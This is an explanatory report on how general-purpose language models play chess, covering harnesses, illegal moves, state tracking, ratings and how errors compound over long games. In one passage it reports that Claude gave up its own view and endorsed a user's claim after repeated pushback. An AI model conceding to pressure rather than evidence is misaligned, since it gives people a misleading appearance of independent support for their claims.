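# What general-purpose language models playing games reveal about consistency over long horizons

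## How a language model plays a game, and what consistency means

A large language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time, choosing a likely continuation of everything written so far. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these models on very large collections of text, then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. A general-purpose model is one that nobody has specially trained for the game it is playing. Researchers now test such models on chess, Go, poker, Diplomacy, puzzles and video games.

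Computer scientists have used chess as a test since the beginnings of artificial intelligence, but the current interest in games is more practical. Companies use the same language models as agents, programs that work through a long task by taking one action after another, and a mistake at any point can spoil the task. Games make mistakes easy to identify precisely, because the rules determine whether each move was allowed and the record preserves every position. The number of dependent steps a task requires from start to finish is its horizon. A game of chess takes dozens of moves and a video game takes many thousands, so the range of horizons is wide enough to show whether a model that handles one step well continues to do so.

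### The playing loop

A language model takes in text and puts out text, so it needs a second program to play a game. This program, the harness, shows the model the game, passes on its moves, handles errors and controls what the model remembers. The published harness for Google DeepMind's *Game Arena*, a platform on which language models play one another, follows the usual cycle. A rules program called OpenSpiel holds the true state of the game. The harness turns that state into a prompt, which contains at least the position and the name of the player to move. The default format for chess positions is Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), a single line of text that lists the pieces row by row, then gives whose turn it is and a few other facts. The prompt can also include the moves played so far or a list of legal moves. The model replies, usually with written reasoning and then a final answer in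 a fixed format. The harness extracts the move from the reply and checks it, OpenSpiel applies it to the board, and the cycle starts again for the other player.

A harness must handle replies that contain no legal move. Game Arena has two options for this. One, "rethinking", prompts the model again a limited number of times, preferably with a note that the last move was illegal. The other takes a vote among several answers to the same prompt. The harness in *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the model three commands: fetch the board, fetch the list of legal moves, and make a move. The model loses the game if it fails three times in a row to give a valid command, or uses up ten exchanges without moving. This harness also keeps no history, so the model sees each position without a record of the moves that led to it.

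Such choices can matter as much as the choice of model. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) explain in *AutoHarness* that an agent is often defined as a model plus a harness, which in its simplest form is a loop that calls the model and rejects unacceptable answers. Illegal moves caused 78% of the losses by Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash model in a Game Arena chess competition. The researchers had Flash write a move checker in code for each of 145 text games, and in test play the checkers let no illegal move through. Across 16 two-player games, Flash with its checkers won 56.3% of the time against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%, even though Flash had not been retrained. A game result therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and a model's score can rise because the harness has taken over part of the work.

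The harness matters most in very long runs. After thousands of steps, the record is too long for the model to take in at once, so the harness has to shorten it. Many harnesses use compaction, which replaces a long record of past steps with a summary.

### Engines, and the sense in which a model is untrained

A chess engine works differently. Stockfish, the strongest conventional engine, stores the board exactly and generates its moves from the rules, so illegal moves do not come up. It searches ahead by considering the replies to each of its moves, then its own answers to those, and so on, and it scores the final positions with an evaluation function. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, describes this combination of search and evaluation as the classic design of all top chess programs. DeepMind's AlphaZero also keeps an exact board and searches ahead, but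 it learned its evaluation by playing against itself, which lets it search far more selectively. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes language models as relying on pattern recognition and a kind of intuition to narrow down the moves. That is a little too simple for "thinking" models, which write out their working at length before they answer and can follow a line of play in it. Still, the working is text, and no program applies the rules to guarantee that the position a model imagines at the end of a line is the one the moves would produce. Google wrote in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* (2025) that Stockfish and AlphaZero would beat every leading language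 model "without a doubt", because language models are not built to specialise in a particular game.

General-purpose models' ability at games is untrained in the sense that no one prepared them specifically for the game. They may still have been exposed to it, because text from the internet includes chess books, opening theory and the records of a great many games. Finding out how far a model's chess depends on such material takes separate tests. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between preparation and exposure. The small open model Qwen3-8B came almost last on its leaderboard. The researchers then trained it on conversations about chess and on selected games, and after that by trial and error with Stockfish grading its moves. The trained version was the best of all the models that answer without a thinking stage, provided the prompt listed the legal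 moves. Only the original version is a general-purpose model at chess. Princeton's Queen is not one either, because it contains part of a chess engine. Its rating drops from 2697 to 514 without that part, as Novaknown reported in *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026).

### Four things a result can measure

"Consistency" covers several abilities, and a model can have one of them without the others.

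The most basic kind of consistency is following the rules. An illegal move is one that the rules forbid in the current position, such as a bishop jumping over a pawn. Researchers do not all count these moves in the same way. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) counts badly written answers together with well-formed moves that break the rules. Badly written answers alone made up 14.4% of the replies from Claude Opus and 0.07% of those from GPT-4o. A high rate of illegal moves may therefore reflect trouble with notation more than with chess. It also doesn't have to mean that the model has lost track of the position, since Liu and colleagues found several models that gave illegal moves fairly often even when given the full list of legal ones.

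State tracking means keeping a correct record of the situation as moves change it. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) define the situation in chess as the contents of all 64 squares, the side to move, the remaining castling rights, any available en passant capture and two move counters. They encode this as 75 labels and give credit only when all 75 are right. Suppose the white king moves forward one square and later moves back. The board may look the same as before, but White can no longer castle. A model that castles here may be applying the castling rule correctly to a wrong record of the game's history.

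A harness that supplies a fresh FEN line before each move does this tracking for the model. To test whether the model can do it alone, researchers have to withhold the board, as Liu and colleagues do in a "blindfold" mode that provides only the moves played. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, gave GPT-4o, now an old model, the first 5 to 50 moves of real games and asked for the resulting position. They scored each answer by playing random four-step continuations from the model's board and checking how many were also legal on the true board. The average score fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest. Yet the chance of a legal next move stayed close to one, so a model can keep making legal moves for some time after it starts getting the position wrong.

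Quality of choice concerns moves that are legal but may be bad, such as leaving the queen where a pawn can take it. Researchers measure it with a chess engine. Kolasani and colleagues use Stockfish to evaluate the position before and after each move, convert the evaluations into winning chances, and call the move a blunder if the player's chance drops by 30 percentage points or more. By their formula, giving away a queen (worth about nine pawns) in a level position cuts the chance from 50% to under 4%. Giving away a queen when already a queen behind lowers it by only about three points, which doesn't count as a blunder. A player can therefore have a low blunder rate because it was already losing badly.

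Holding to a plan is the hardest of these to measure. A well-known chess combination sacrifices the queen next to the enemy king, forcing a rook to capture it, and then mates with a knight because the rook blocks the king's escape. A model that plays the sacrifice but not the knight move has lost its queen for nothing. Puzzles with several moves test for this, and Liu and colleagues count one as solved only if every move matches the solution. But they show the model the current board at each step, so it might find the knight move without having planned it. Whole games give some indirect evidence. A single FEN line does not show earlier positions, and before Liu and colleagues added the last ten moves to the prompt, their games often ended in a draw because the same position had come up five times.

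### Elo ratings

Most chess results come as an Elo rating, a number for playing strength in which the difference between two players predicts the expected score between them. A win scores 1, a draw a half and a loss 0. If a player has rating A and the opponent has rating B, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

A player's expected score is 0.5 against an opponent with the same rating and about 0.91 against one rated 400 points lower. To rate a language model, Kolasani and colleagues played it against a commercial engine set to known strengths, then looked for the rating at which the model's expected total matched its actual total. This gave OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, a rating of 758. At that rating, o3 should score about 95% against an opponent rated 250, 51% against one rated 750 and 3% against one rated 1375.

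An Elo rating is meaningful only relative to its pool of opponents. Kolasani and colleagues tie their ratings to the website chess.com, while Game Arena's ratings come from models playing one another, so a rating of 1000 may represent different strengths on the two scales. An Elo rating also averages over everything that happens in a game. A model that plays thirty strong moves and then starts playing badly may end up with the same rating as a model that is mediocre throughout, and a person relying on either would want to know the difference.

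### Collapse and run-to-run variance

The first of those models shows a collapse, meaning a marked and lasting fall in the quality of play within a run or match that had been going well. Detecting a collapse requires a score for every move, and isolated clusters of errors aren't enough because they can occur by chance. A player with an independent 10% chance of blundering on each move will blunder twice in a row in about 30% of 40-move games. A decline suggests something about the model only if it persists or recurs at a similar stage in other games.

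Run-to-run variance is how much the result changes when the same model repeats the same task under the same conditions. Some variance is normal, because language models usually pick among likely continuations partly at random. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, convert it into a consistency score. They run each task several times, take the share r of runs that succeed, compute (2r − 1)², and average over tasks. A task the model always completes scores 1, one it completes nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one it completes half the time scores 0. A task it always fails also scores 1, so consistency in this sense is separate from ability. A single impressive game is weak evidence of either.

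### How small errors add up

A short calculation explains why long games are so demanding. Let p be the per-step accuracy, the probability that a model carries out a single step correctly, and suppose that each step is independent of the rest. The chance of n faultless steps in a row is then p^n. Setting p^n equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives the longest horizon the model can reach at that rate:

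n = ln(s) / ln(p).

At p = 0.99, a model gets through 40 moves without error 67% of the time and through 200 moves 13% of the time, and its 50% horizon is about 69 moves. At p = 0.999, the 50% horizon is about 693 moves. The two models would differ by less than one percentage point on a test of single moves, but one can go ten times as far as the other. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude from this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that what looks like slow progress on short tests may be fast progress on long tasks.

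They also state that the formula assumes accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that no error can be repaired. Neither assumption holds in real play.

A model's errors are not independent, because it reads its own earlier output. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers changed the earlier answers in the models' history. When the history had no errors, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the models did on the next turn, even though the new sum was no harder. A few early mistakes may therefore lead to a collapse by making later mistakes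 more likely. The thinking versions of the Qwen3 models did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

A model can win at chess without playing faultlessly, so p^n can badly understate its chance of winning a long game. Some harnesses let the model try again after an illegal move, and a blunder does no harm if the opponent fails to punish it. The formula fits better in tasks where one wrong step means failure.

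Whether agents on practical tasks follow the formula is still in dispute. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that the formula roughly described a set of software and research tasks when their length was measured in the minutes a human would need instead of in steps. Under the formula, each agent has a half-life, so an agent that completes an hour's work half the time completes two hours' work a quarter of the time. Ord took this as a sign that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. He withdrew the half-life hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because a new analysis suggested that the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds.

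Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that curves of success against task length cannot show this. If an agent fails 10% of steps on half its tasks and 0.1% on the other half, its average failure rate is about 5% on the first step. By step 41, nearly all the attempts that haven't yet failed are on the easier tasks, so the average has fallen to 0.25%, even though the rate on each task has stayed the same. Running each task more than once helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time at a given length. If it has a 50% chance on every task, two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If it always solves half the tasks and never the rest, both runs will succeed half the time.

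Repeating runs does not remove the assumption that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested this assumption in four experiments on two open reasoning models. In each experiment, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Much of the drop came from the longer lists in the longer version's prompt. Per-step accuracy measured on a short task may therefore be too high for a long one, even before the model makes a mistake.

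## Chess games against random players and weak engines

Beating an opponent who moves at random takes little chess skill. A random player gives pieces away and ignores threats, so anyone who knows the rules can win by capturing those pieces and then delivering checkmate. But the player has to keep producing legal moves in a usable form until the game ends, which may take a hundred moves. Kolasani and colleagues chose a random opponent for LLM Chess because they wanted to know whether a language model could finish a game at all before they measured how well it played.

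### Games against a random opponent

The study tested more than 50 models, each of which played at least 30 games as Black. Models play using the three commands described earlier. A model wins only by checkmate. It loses if the random player checkmates it, or if the harness ends the game after three invalid replies in a row or ten exchanges without a move. A game is drawn if there is a stalemate (the player to move has no legal move but is not in check), too few pieces remain for a checkmate, the same position occurs five times, 75 moves pass without a capture or pawn move, or each side has made 100 moves.

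The score, which Kolasani and colleagues call Win/Loss, is

50% + (wins − losses) / (2 × games).

A model that draws every game scores 50%, and so does a model that wins half its games and loses the other half.

Thirty-five models scored zero because the harness stopped all their games early. Another 44 scored above zero, and the table gives their results as percentages of games.

| | Broken off | Drawn | Lost by checkmate | Won by checkmate |
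|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 thinking models | 24.4 | 30.2 | 0.0 | 45.4 |
| Average of 29 other models | 71.9 | 24.6 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| o3 (medium effort) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| o3 (low effort) | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 0.0 | 90.0 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.0 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.0 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Only o3 at medium effort won all its games, in about 20 moves each. The random player hardly ever won through its moves on the board, and most of the models' losses were forfeits.

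The draws are a different kind of failure. GPT-4o never forfeited, but its games lasted an average of 97 moves out of a possible 100. It followed the instructions but made no progress. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small thinking model, had a related problem at its low setting. It never forfeited in a larger set of 74 games, but fewer than half ended in checkmate, while 28% reached the move limit and 18% ended in stalemate. Stalemate against a random player usually means that the stronger side had a winning position but trapped a nearly bare king without attacking it, a common beginner's mistake.

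Kolasani and colleagues also counted mistakes. Per 1,000 moves, the models averaged about 123 replies in which the harness could find no valid command and 75 attempts at an illegal move. Some of the illegal attempts came after the model had fetched the list of legal moves. The researchers conclude that the models fail mostly because they can't use the commands, and the counts support this. The reasons games ended abnormally are harder to interpret, because the largest category, "too many wrong actions" (about 65%), includes both illegal moves and unreadable replies. Another 14% of these games ended because the model used up the ten exchanges, typically by repeatedly fetching the board and the list of moves, and 21% ended because of technical errors such as timeouts.

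An isolated mistake does not lose a game under these rules. A model that garbled one reply in twenty at random would do so three times in a row only about once in 8,000 tries. A model that forfeits often is therefore either making mistakes far more frequently or repeating a mistake after the harness reports it.

### What happens when the harness changes

Kolasani and colleagues varied the harness to see how much it contributed to these results. They used two thinking models, o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, both at low effort, and ran 30 games against the random player for each version. The table gives the Win/Loss scores.

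| Version of the harness | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board always in the prompt | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| Both in the prompt, "make a move" the only command | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| Board as a FEN line | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| Board as a FEN line, no legal-move list | 36.7 | 86.7 |
| Earlier moves added | 75.0 | 76.7 |
| Earlier moves added, "make a move" the only command | 66.7 | 95.0 |

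With 30 games, turning one draw into a win adds 1.7 points, so the small differences mean little. The large ones matter more, especially o4-mini's rise from 73.3% to 96.7% when the harness gave it the board and the legal moves. Its wins exceeded its losses by 28 in those 30 games, compared with 14 under the standard harness. Fewer forfeits can explain little or none of this rise, because o4-mini had no forfeits in the larger set of games under the standard harness. The model evidently played better chess when it didn't have to use commands to get that information. Kolasani and colleagues attribute this to models struggling to choose the commands they need.

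Notation mattered about as much for o4-mini. The standard harness draws the board with chess symbols, and replacing the drawing with a FEN line raised o4-mini's score by more than 20 points. Grok 3 Mini scored almost the same with either format.

When the board was given in FEN, removing the list of legal moves lowered o4-mini's score by about 8 points and Grok 3 Mini's by about 27. The researchers had to use FEN for this test because the drawn board does not show castling rights. Without the list, o4-mini scored 86.7%, higher than its 73.3% in the standard setup, but that comparison also includes the change from the drawn board to FEN.

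Adding the earlier moves to the prompt cut o4-mini's blunder rate from 11.2% of moves to 1.6% but raised its score by only 3 points. Its trouble finishing won games may explain the small gain. In a won game, a player can lose half a point by shuffling pieces until the move limit without blundering, or by making a single blunder that causes stalemate.

### A strong player paired with a careful one

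DeepSeek R1, a thinking model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, can play well enough to beat the random player but often fails to give a usable answer. Kolasani and colleagues tried to fix this by combining R1 with other models. At each step, R1 and two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini each proposed a reply, and a "synthesizer" model read all three and wrote the final one. In their paper, they identify the synthesizer as GPT-4.1-mini in one place and the larger GPT-4.1 in another. Neither is a thinking model, and both follow instructions better than R1.

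In the mixed team, R1's Win/Loss score rose from 32.3% to 62.9%, and its "game duration" from 62.4% to 100%. The paper describes game duration as the share of games that ended naturally, but in its full results the harness broke off 58.1% of R1's games, which would make that share 41.9%, not 62.4%. *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, the project's public results page, defines the measure as the average share of the maximum game length that a model completes before an interruption. That definition makes 62.4% plausible. Under either definition, 100% means that the harness broke off none of the mixed team's games.

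Unless the team lost games by checkmate to a random player, it won only slightly more often than R1 alone, and most of R1's forfeits became draws. In the full results, R1 alone won 7 of its 31 games (23%), drew 6 and forfeited 18. The team's score of 62.9% means that its wins exceeded its losses by about 26% of games. The same method helped Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro more, raising its score from 41.9% to 78.9%. Gemini won 36% of its games alone, and its team must have won at least 58%.

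GPT-4.1-mini could not have produced these wins by itself. When it filled every role, the team won no games, even though the harness broke none off. R1's case thus separates the two kinds of failure fairly well. Its forfeits were format failures, since another model could remove them without being better at chess. Once they were gone, R1's team still drew most of its games against an opponent with no skill. The choice of synthesizer also mattered. When the researchers gave the job to o4-mini at low effort, it commented on the quality of the proposals instead of choosing a move.

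### The rating of 758

Games against a random opponent cannot show which model is stronger when both win every time. Kolasani and colleagues now say that the thinking models of 2025 have saturated this test. They tested the stronger models against Dragon 1, a commercial chess engine with adjustable skill. Its weakest level corresponds to a rating of about 250 on chess.com, and each further level adds 125 points.

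The rating of 758 for o3 at low effort comes from about 33 games at each of six levels. It puts o3 somewhat above the average chess.com player, at 611, and far above the random player, at −122. But the rating fits o3's results poorly. By the earlier calculation, a player with this rating should score about 95% against the weakest level, 51% against level 5 and 3% against level 10. Kolasani and colleagues recorded 82%, 72% and 3%, so o3 did worse than expected against the weakest level and much better against level 5. Perhaps the engine's lower levels differ less in practice than their ratings suggest. Or perhaps o3 loses a certain share of games through its own mistakes, whoever the opponent is, which would matter more than the rating to someone relying on o3.

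Some games against the engine failed because the model ran out of time, not because of its chess or formatting. At high effort, o4-mini spent more than ten minutes reasoning and timed out in 6 of 33 games at the engine's weakest level and 8 of 30 at the next. With a 60-minute limit, 4 of 6 games still timed out.

### ChessArena and an opponent of human amateur level

Liu and colleagues presented ChessArena at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2026. They ran more than 800 games among 13 language models, a random player and Maia-1100, an engine that imitates human amateurs. Maia-1100 is rated about 1600 on the chess site Lichess, roughly average for human players there. Liu and colleagues used four modes of play. "Bullet" forbids written reasoning, "blitz" allows it, "standard" is for thinking models, and "blindfold" replaces the board with the record of moves. They rated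 players with Glicko, a system similar to Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

No model beat Maia-1100, which was rated 2220 in this pool. The best model, o3, reached 1948, followed by ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking at 1830 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1819. The random player was rated 1524, above three of DeepSeek-V3's four configurations and both of Qwen3-235B's. Liu and colleagues explain that models fall below random play mainly because they forfeit games. The random player never forfeits because it picks from the list of legal moves.

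In a separate test of single moves, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 positions from ChessArena games and asked models for a move in each, with and without the list. The table gives the percentage of answers that were legal moves.

| Model | Board and list | Board only | Record of moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.6 | 98.0 | 86.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 99.8 | 90.7 | 43.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4 | 85.5 | 68.7 |
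| DeepSeek R1 | 100.0 | 82.5 | 44.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5 | 71.6 | 72.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.6 | 68.4 | 77.3 |

With the list, every model here gives a legal move at least 97% of the time. Without it, all but o3 become much less reliable. A model that gives a legal move 85% of the time has only a 20% chance of getting through ten moves without an illegal one.

Giving models a list of legal moves did not reliably help them choose good ones. GPT-4.1 picked one of Stockfish's top three moves 29.3% of the time without the list and 25.9% with it. o3 went from 62.0% to 58.7%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from 18.2% to 26.1%. For comparison, Maia-1100 scored 78.3% and the random player 14.8%. With the list, a model that would otherwise forfeit may therefore complete its games but still play badly.

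Without the board, the thinking models R1 and Doubao made about half as many legal moves, while the non-thinking GPT-4.1 stayed at about 72% legal moves. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that R1 and Doubao were trying to rebuild the board from the moves, which became very hard in long games. GPT-4.1 mostly continued from the last move in the conversation, which the researchers describe as closer to guessing. That stability isn't evidence of better state tracking, because GPT-4.1 seems to have made little attempt to track the board.

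### Do illegal moves mean that the model has lost the board?

*ChessBench* (2026) reports a "coherence" score, which is the share of a model's moves that are legal multiplied by the share of its games that contain no illegal move. The best score in July 2026 was 0.915, for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Since the share of legal moves cannot exceed 1, the share of games without an illegal move must be at least 0.915, so at most 8.5% of GPT-5.4's games contained an illegal move. If 99% of its moves were legal, the figure would be 7.6%.

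If the games are all equally long, the formula also gives a lower limit. The share of illegal moves then cannot exceed the share of games that contain one, so m is at least as large as g. Therefore g² is at most 0.915 and g at most 0.957, which means at least 4.3% of the games had an illegal move. The upper limit on the share of games with an illegal move is 23.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which has a coherence of 0.764, and 28.4% for o3, which has a coherence of 0.716.

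These scores appear in a summary written by Anthropic's Claude, which jonathan (2026) posted on a York University website in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*. The summary goes much further than the scores, treating illegal moves as direct evidence that language models have no adequate internal model of the board, and weak play as the consequence. According to jonathan, Claude first disputed this view and accepted it after repeated pushback, so its agreement adds little support to the argument, which depends on the evidence.

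The main evidence is that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its rate of legal moves from 8% to 73%. This shows that Opus had trouble working out which moves were legal, but not why. The list would help a model that had lost track of the pieces as much as one that knew where they were but misapplied the rules. *ChessBench* acknowledges this in its discussion of the result but not in its conclusion. Losing track of the pieces also can't explain the remaining 27% of answers, which were illegal even though Opus only had to copy a move from the list.

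Liu and colleagues tested knowledge of the board more directly. They gave models a position, named a square, and asked which piece stood there and what legal moves it had. R1 identified every piece in 200 trials. It found 98.4% of the legal moves, and 99.2% of the moves it gave were legal. Yet when R1 had to choose a move from the same kind of board description, without a list of legal moves, 17.5% of its answers were illegal. It could read the board and apply the rules when asked about one piece, but did not always do so when choosing a move. Weaker models fit the summary's claim better. Qwen3-8B, for example, named the right piece only 36% of the time.

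Newer models still give some illegal answers even when they are given the list of legal moves. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 559 puzzles in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*. Excluding one model that could only choose from the list, the rate of illegal answers ranged from 0.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 9.0% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor. The researchers suggest bad formatting as a possible cause. Muse Spark solved 31.9% of the puzzles, and GPT-5.6 Luna solved almost the same share, 31.7%, with only 0.5% illegal answers.

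A legal move doesn't prove that a model has a correct record of the board, any more than an illegal move proves that it has none. In the experiment by Harang and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4o usually still had a legal next move long after its record of the position had gone wrong. The blindfold results are better evidence of failed state tracking, because the same model does much worse when it has to work out the position from the moves. Researchers can also look for a representation of the board inside the model. Lesort and colleagues cite work by Karvonen that did this with probes, small programs for reading the position from a model's internal activity. But Karvonen studied models trained on chess transcripts, so the question remains open for general-purpose models.

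### The models of late 2026

ChessArena's finding that no language model could beat Maia-1100 applies to the models of 2025. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a leaderboard with results up to November 2026, rates many newer models well above Maia-1100. The leaderboard fixes Maia-1100 at 1628, Maia-1900 (a stronger version) at 1816 and a random player at 400, and rates language models by their results against these and one another. Its harness gives each model the position, the moves so far and the model's own earlier reasoning. A model gets one retry after an illegal move, and a second illegal move forfeits the game.

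| Model and thinking setting | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (medium) | 2025 | 1902 to 2148 | 36 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| o3 | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 | 27 | 99.2% |
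| GPT-5.4 (high) | 1148 | 956 to 1339 | 30 | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | −53 | −141 to 35 | 211 | 83.5% |

The samples are small, so the order of the top few models could easily change, but the gap between them and the models from 2025 is much larger than the uncertainty. O3 is about 290 points below Maia-1100 here, close to the 272-point gap in ChessArena, while GPT-6 Astra's entire interval is above both versions of Maia.

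Models now rarely make illegal moves, but they still make some. If mistakes were independent, GPT-6 Astra, whose moves are legal 99.5% of the time, would have an 82% chance of playing 40 moves without an illegal one. Claude Fable 5.2, at 98.2%, would have a 48% chance, so the retry still matters.

Models that nearly always move legally can still differ widely in strength. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both at high effort, each moved legally 99.7% of the time, but their ratings are 1148 and 2178. The frequency of illegal moves can't explain that gap, which contradicts the summary's claim that weak play follows from illegal moves.

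Ratings also depend heavily on the test conditions. Gemini 3 Pro has a rating of 1963 over 51 games with high thinking effort, but 623 over 34 games with medium effort. *ChessBench* rates Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1149 and GPT-5.5 at 1119. On the Lichess-based leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro is above 2000 at both of its settings, while GPT-5.5 is never higher than 523. A different zero point would shift both models' ratings equally, so it can't explain this gap of roughly 1,500 points. The two benchmarks must differ in their prompts, settings or opponents in ways that help one model and hurt the other.

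OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that only continues a text, is the leaderboard's strongest model without a thinking stage. It has a rating of 1643 over 118 games, with 99.6% of its moves legal at the first attempt. Its rating is slightly higher than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, a thinking model released in July 2026. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work on GPT-3.5's chess and attribute its success to memorised patterns.

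## Chess positions the models are unlikely to have seen

A player can find a good move by working it out or by remembering it, and a rating from full games does not distinguish the two. Language models' training data includes a great deal of chess, so they may often be remembering. To test this, researchers have given them positions unlikely to appear in any book or game record.

### Game records in the training text

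AI companies seldom disclose what their training text contains, but *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (OpenAI, 2023) reports in an appendix that GPT-4's training data included chess games in Portable Game Notation (PGN). A PGN record lists a game's moves after details such as the players' names and ratings. OpenAI included only games by players rated 1800 or higher, about the standard of a good club player. A model trained to continue these records learns to predict what a fairly strong player would do next.

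This may explain a strange result from November 2024, when a blogger who writes as Dynomight reported that most language models were terrible at chess but that GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the last non-chat model OpenAI still offered, was good at it. *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) describes Dynomight's next experiments. Two changes to the prompt helped GPT-4o most: including three examples of a game and a valid next move, and having the model repeat all the earlier moves before adding its own. GPT-4o then played almost as well as the older model.

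Willison thinks OpenAI's training data explains why no other company's models showed any talent for chess at the time. This is plausible, but OpenAI's statement covers only GPT-4, and applying it to GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is a guess. Training data also can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's play changed so much with the prompt. Repeating the moves makes a conversation resemble a PGN record, which a good move naturally continues.

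A model can predict moves well without having memorised the games. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker checked how soon a game reaches new positions. They simulated 50 games, picking each move from an engine's top three, and looked up every position in a database of more than 2.7 million games by strong players. New positions appeared after about nine moves and were most common around move 30, so even a model that had memorised the whole database could not rely on it for most of a game.

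### Sorting positions by familiarity

For their main experiment, Pleiss and colleagues built three sets of 500 positions. The first contains openings that occur at least 1,000 times in the database. For the second, they played ten random legal moves for each side from the starting position and discarded any resulting position that was in the database. These boards look odd but keep much of the usual structure. For the third, they put both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. They rejected impossible boards, positions in checkmate or stalemate, and any position found in the database. The models received each position as a FEN line, without a list of legal moves, and had to recommend a move.

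The researchers could not inspect the training text, so their sorting is an estimate. They argue that putting positions in the wrong set would make the results for the three sets look more alike.

They graded the moves by centipawn loss. A centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn, and the loss is the amount by which a move worsens the player's position according to Stockfish:

loss = min(max(0, value before − value after), 1000).

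A move that turns a level position into one that is three pawns worse has a loss of 300. A move with a loss under 10 is about as good as the engine's choice, and one with a loss well above 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000, the same as being checkmated.

GPT-3.5 (the chat model, not the Instruct version that plays well) gave an illegal move in 74.7% of positions, GPT-4o in 41.5%, and GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting in 33.8%. On the random placements, all three gave illegal moves at least 70% of the time. Because illegal moves were penalized, the three models had a higher average loss than a player choosing legal moves at random, except for GPT-5 in the openings.

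Each model wrote its move twice, once in standard chess notation and once as a pair of squares, such as e2e4. The percentages above use the standard notation. The table uses the pairs of squares, which give somewhat different rates but the same pattern.

| Model | Illegal moves (%): openings | Random play | Random placement | Average loss on legal moves: openings | Random play | Random placement |
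|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 | 54 | 394 | 749 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 | 36 | 325 | 535 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 | 26 | 292 | 537 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 9 | 70 | 186 |

Excluding the illegal moves does not remove the decline. In the openings, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost about a quarter as much per move as random legal play. On the random placements, it and the two older models did no better than random legal play.

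That last comparison may be somewhat unfair to the models. The random player's average covers all 500 boards, including those where a check leaves only one or two legal moves and few ways to choose badly. The models' averages cover only the boards where the models found a legal move, which they did less often when in check.

Checks strongly affect these results. The player to move is in check in 54% of the random placements, compared with 0.4% of the openings, and must deal with the check at once. In one example, White needed to move the king out of check and could then promote a pawn. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn immediately, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning captured something with a knight. Both moves left the king in check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 answered the check with a legal capture that threw the game away.

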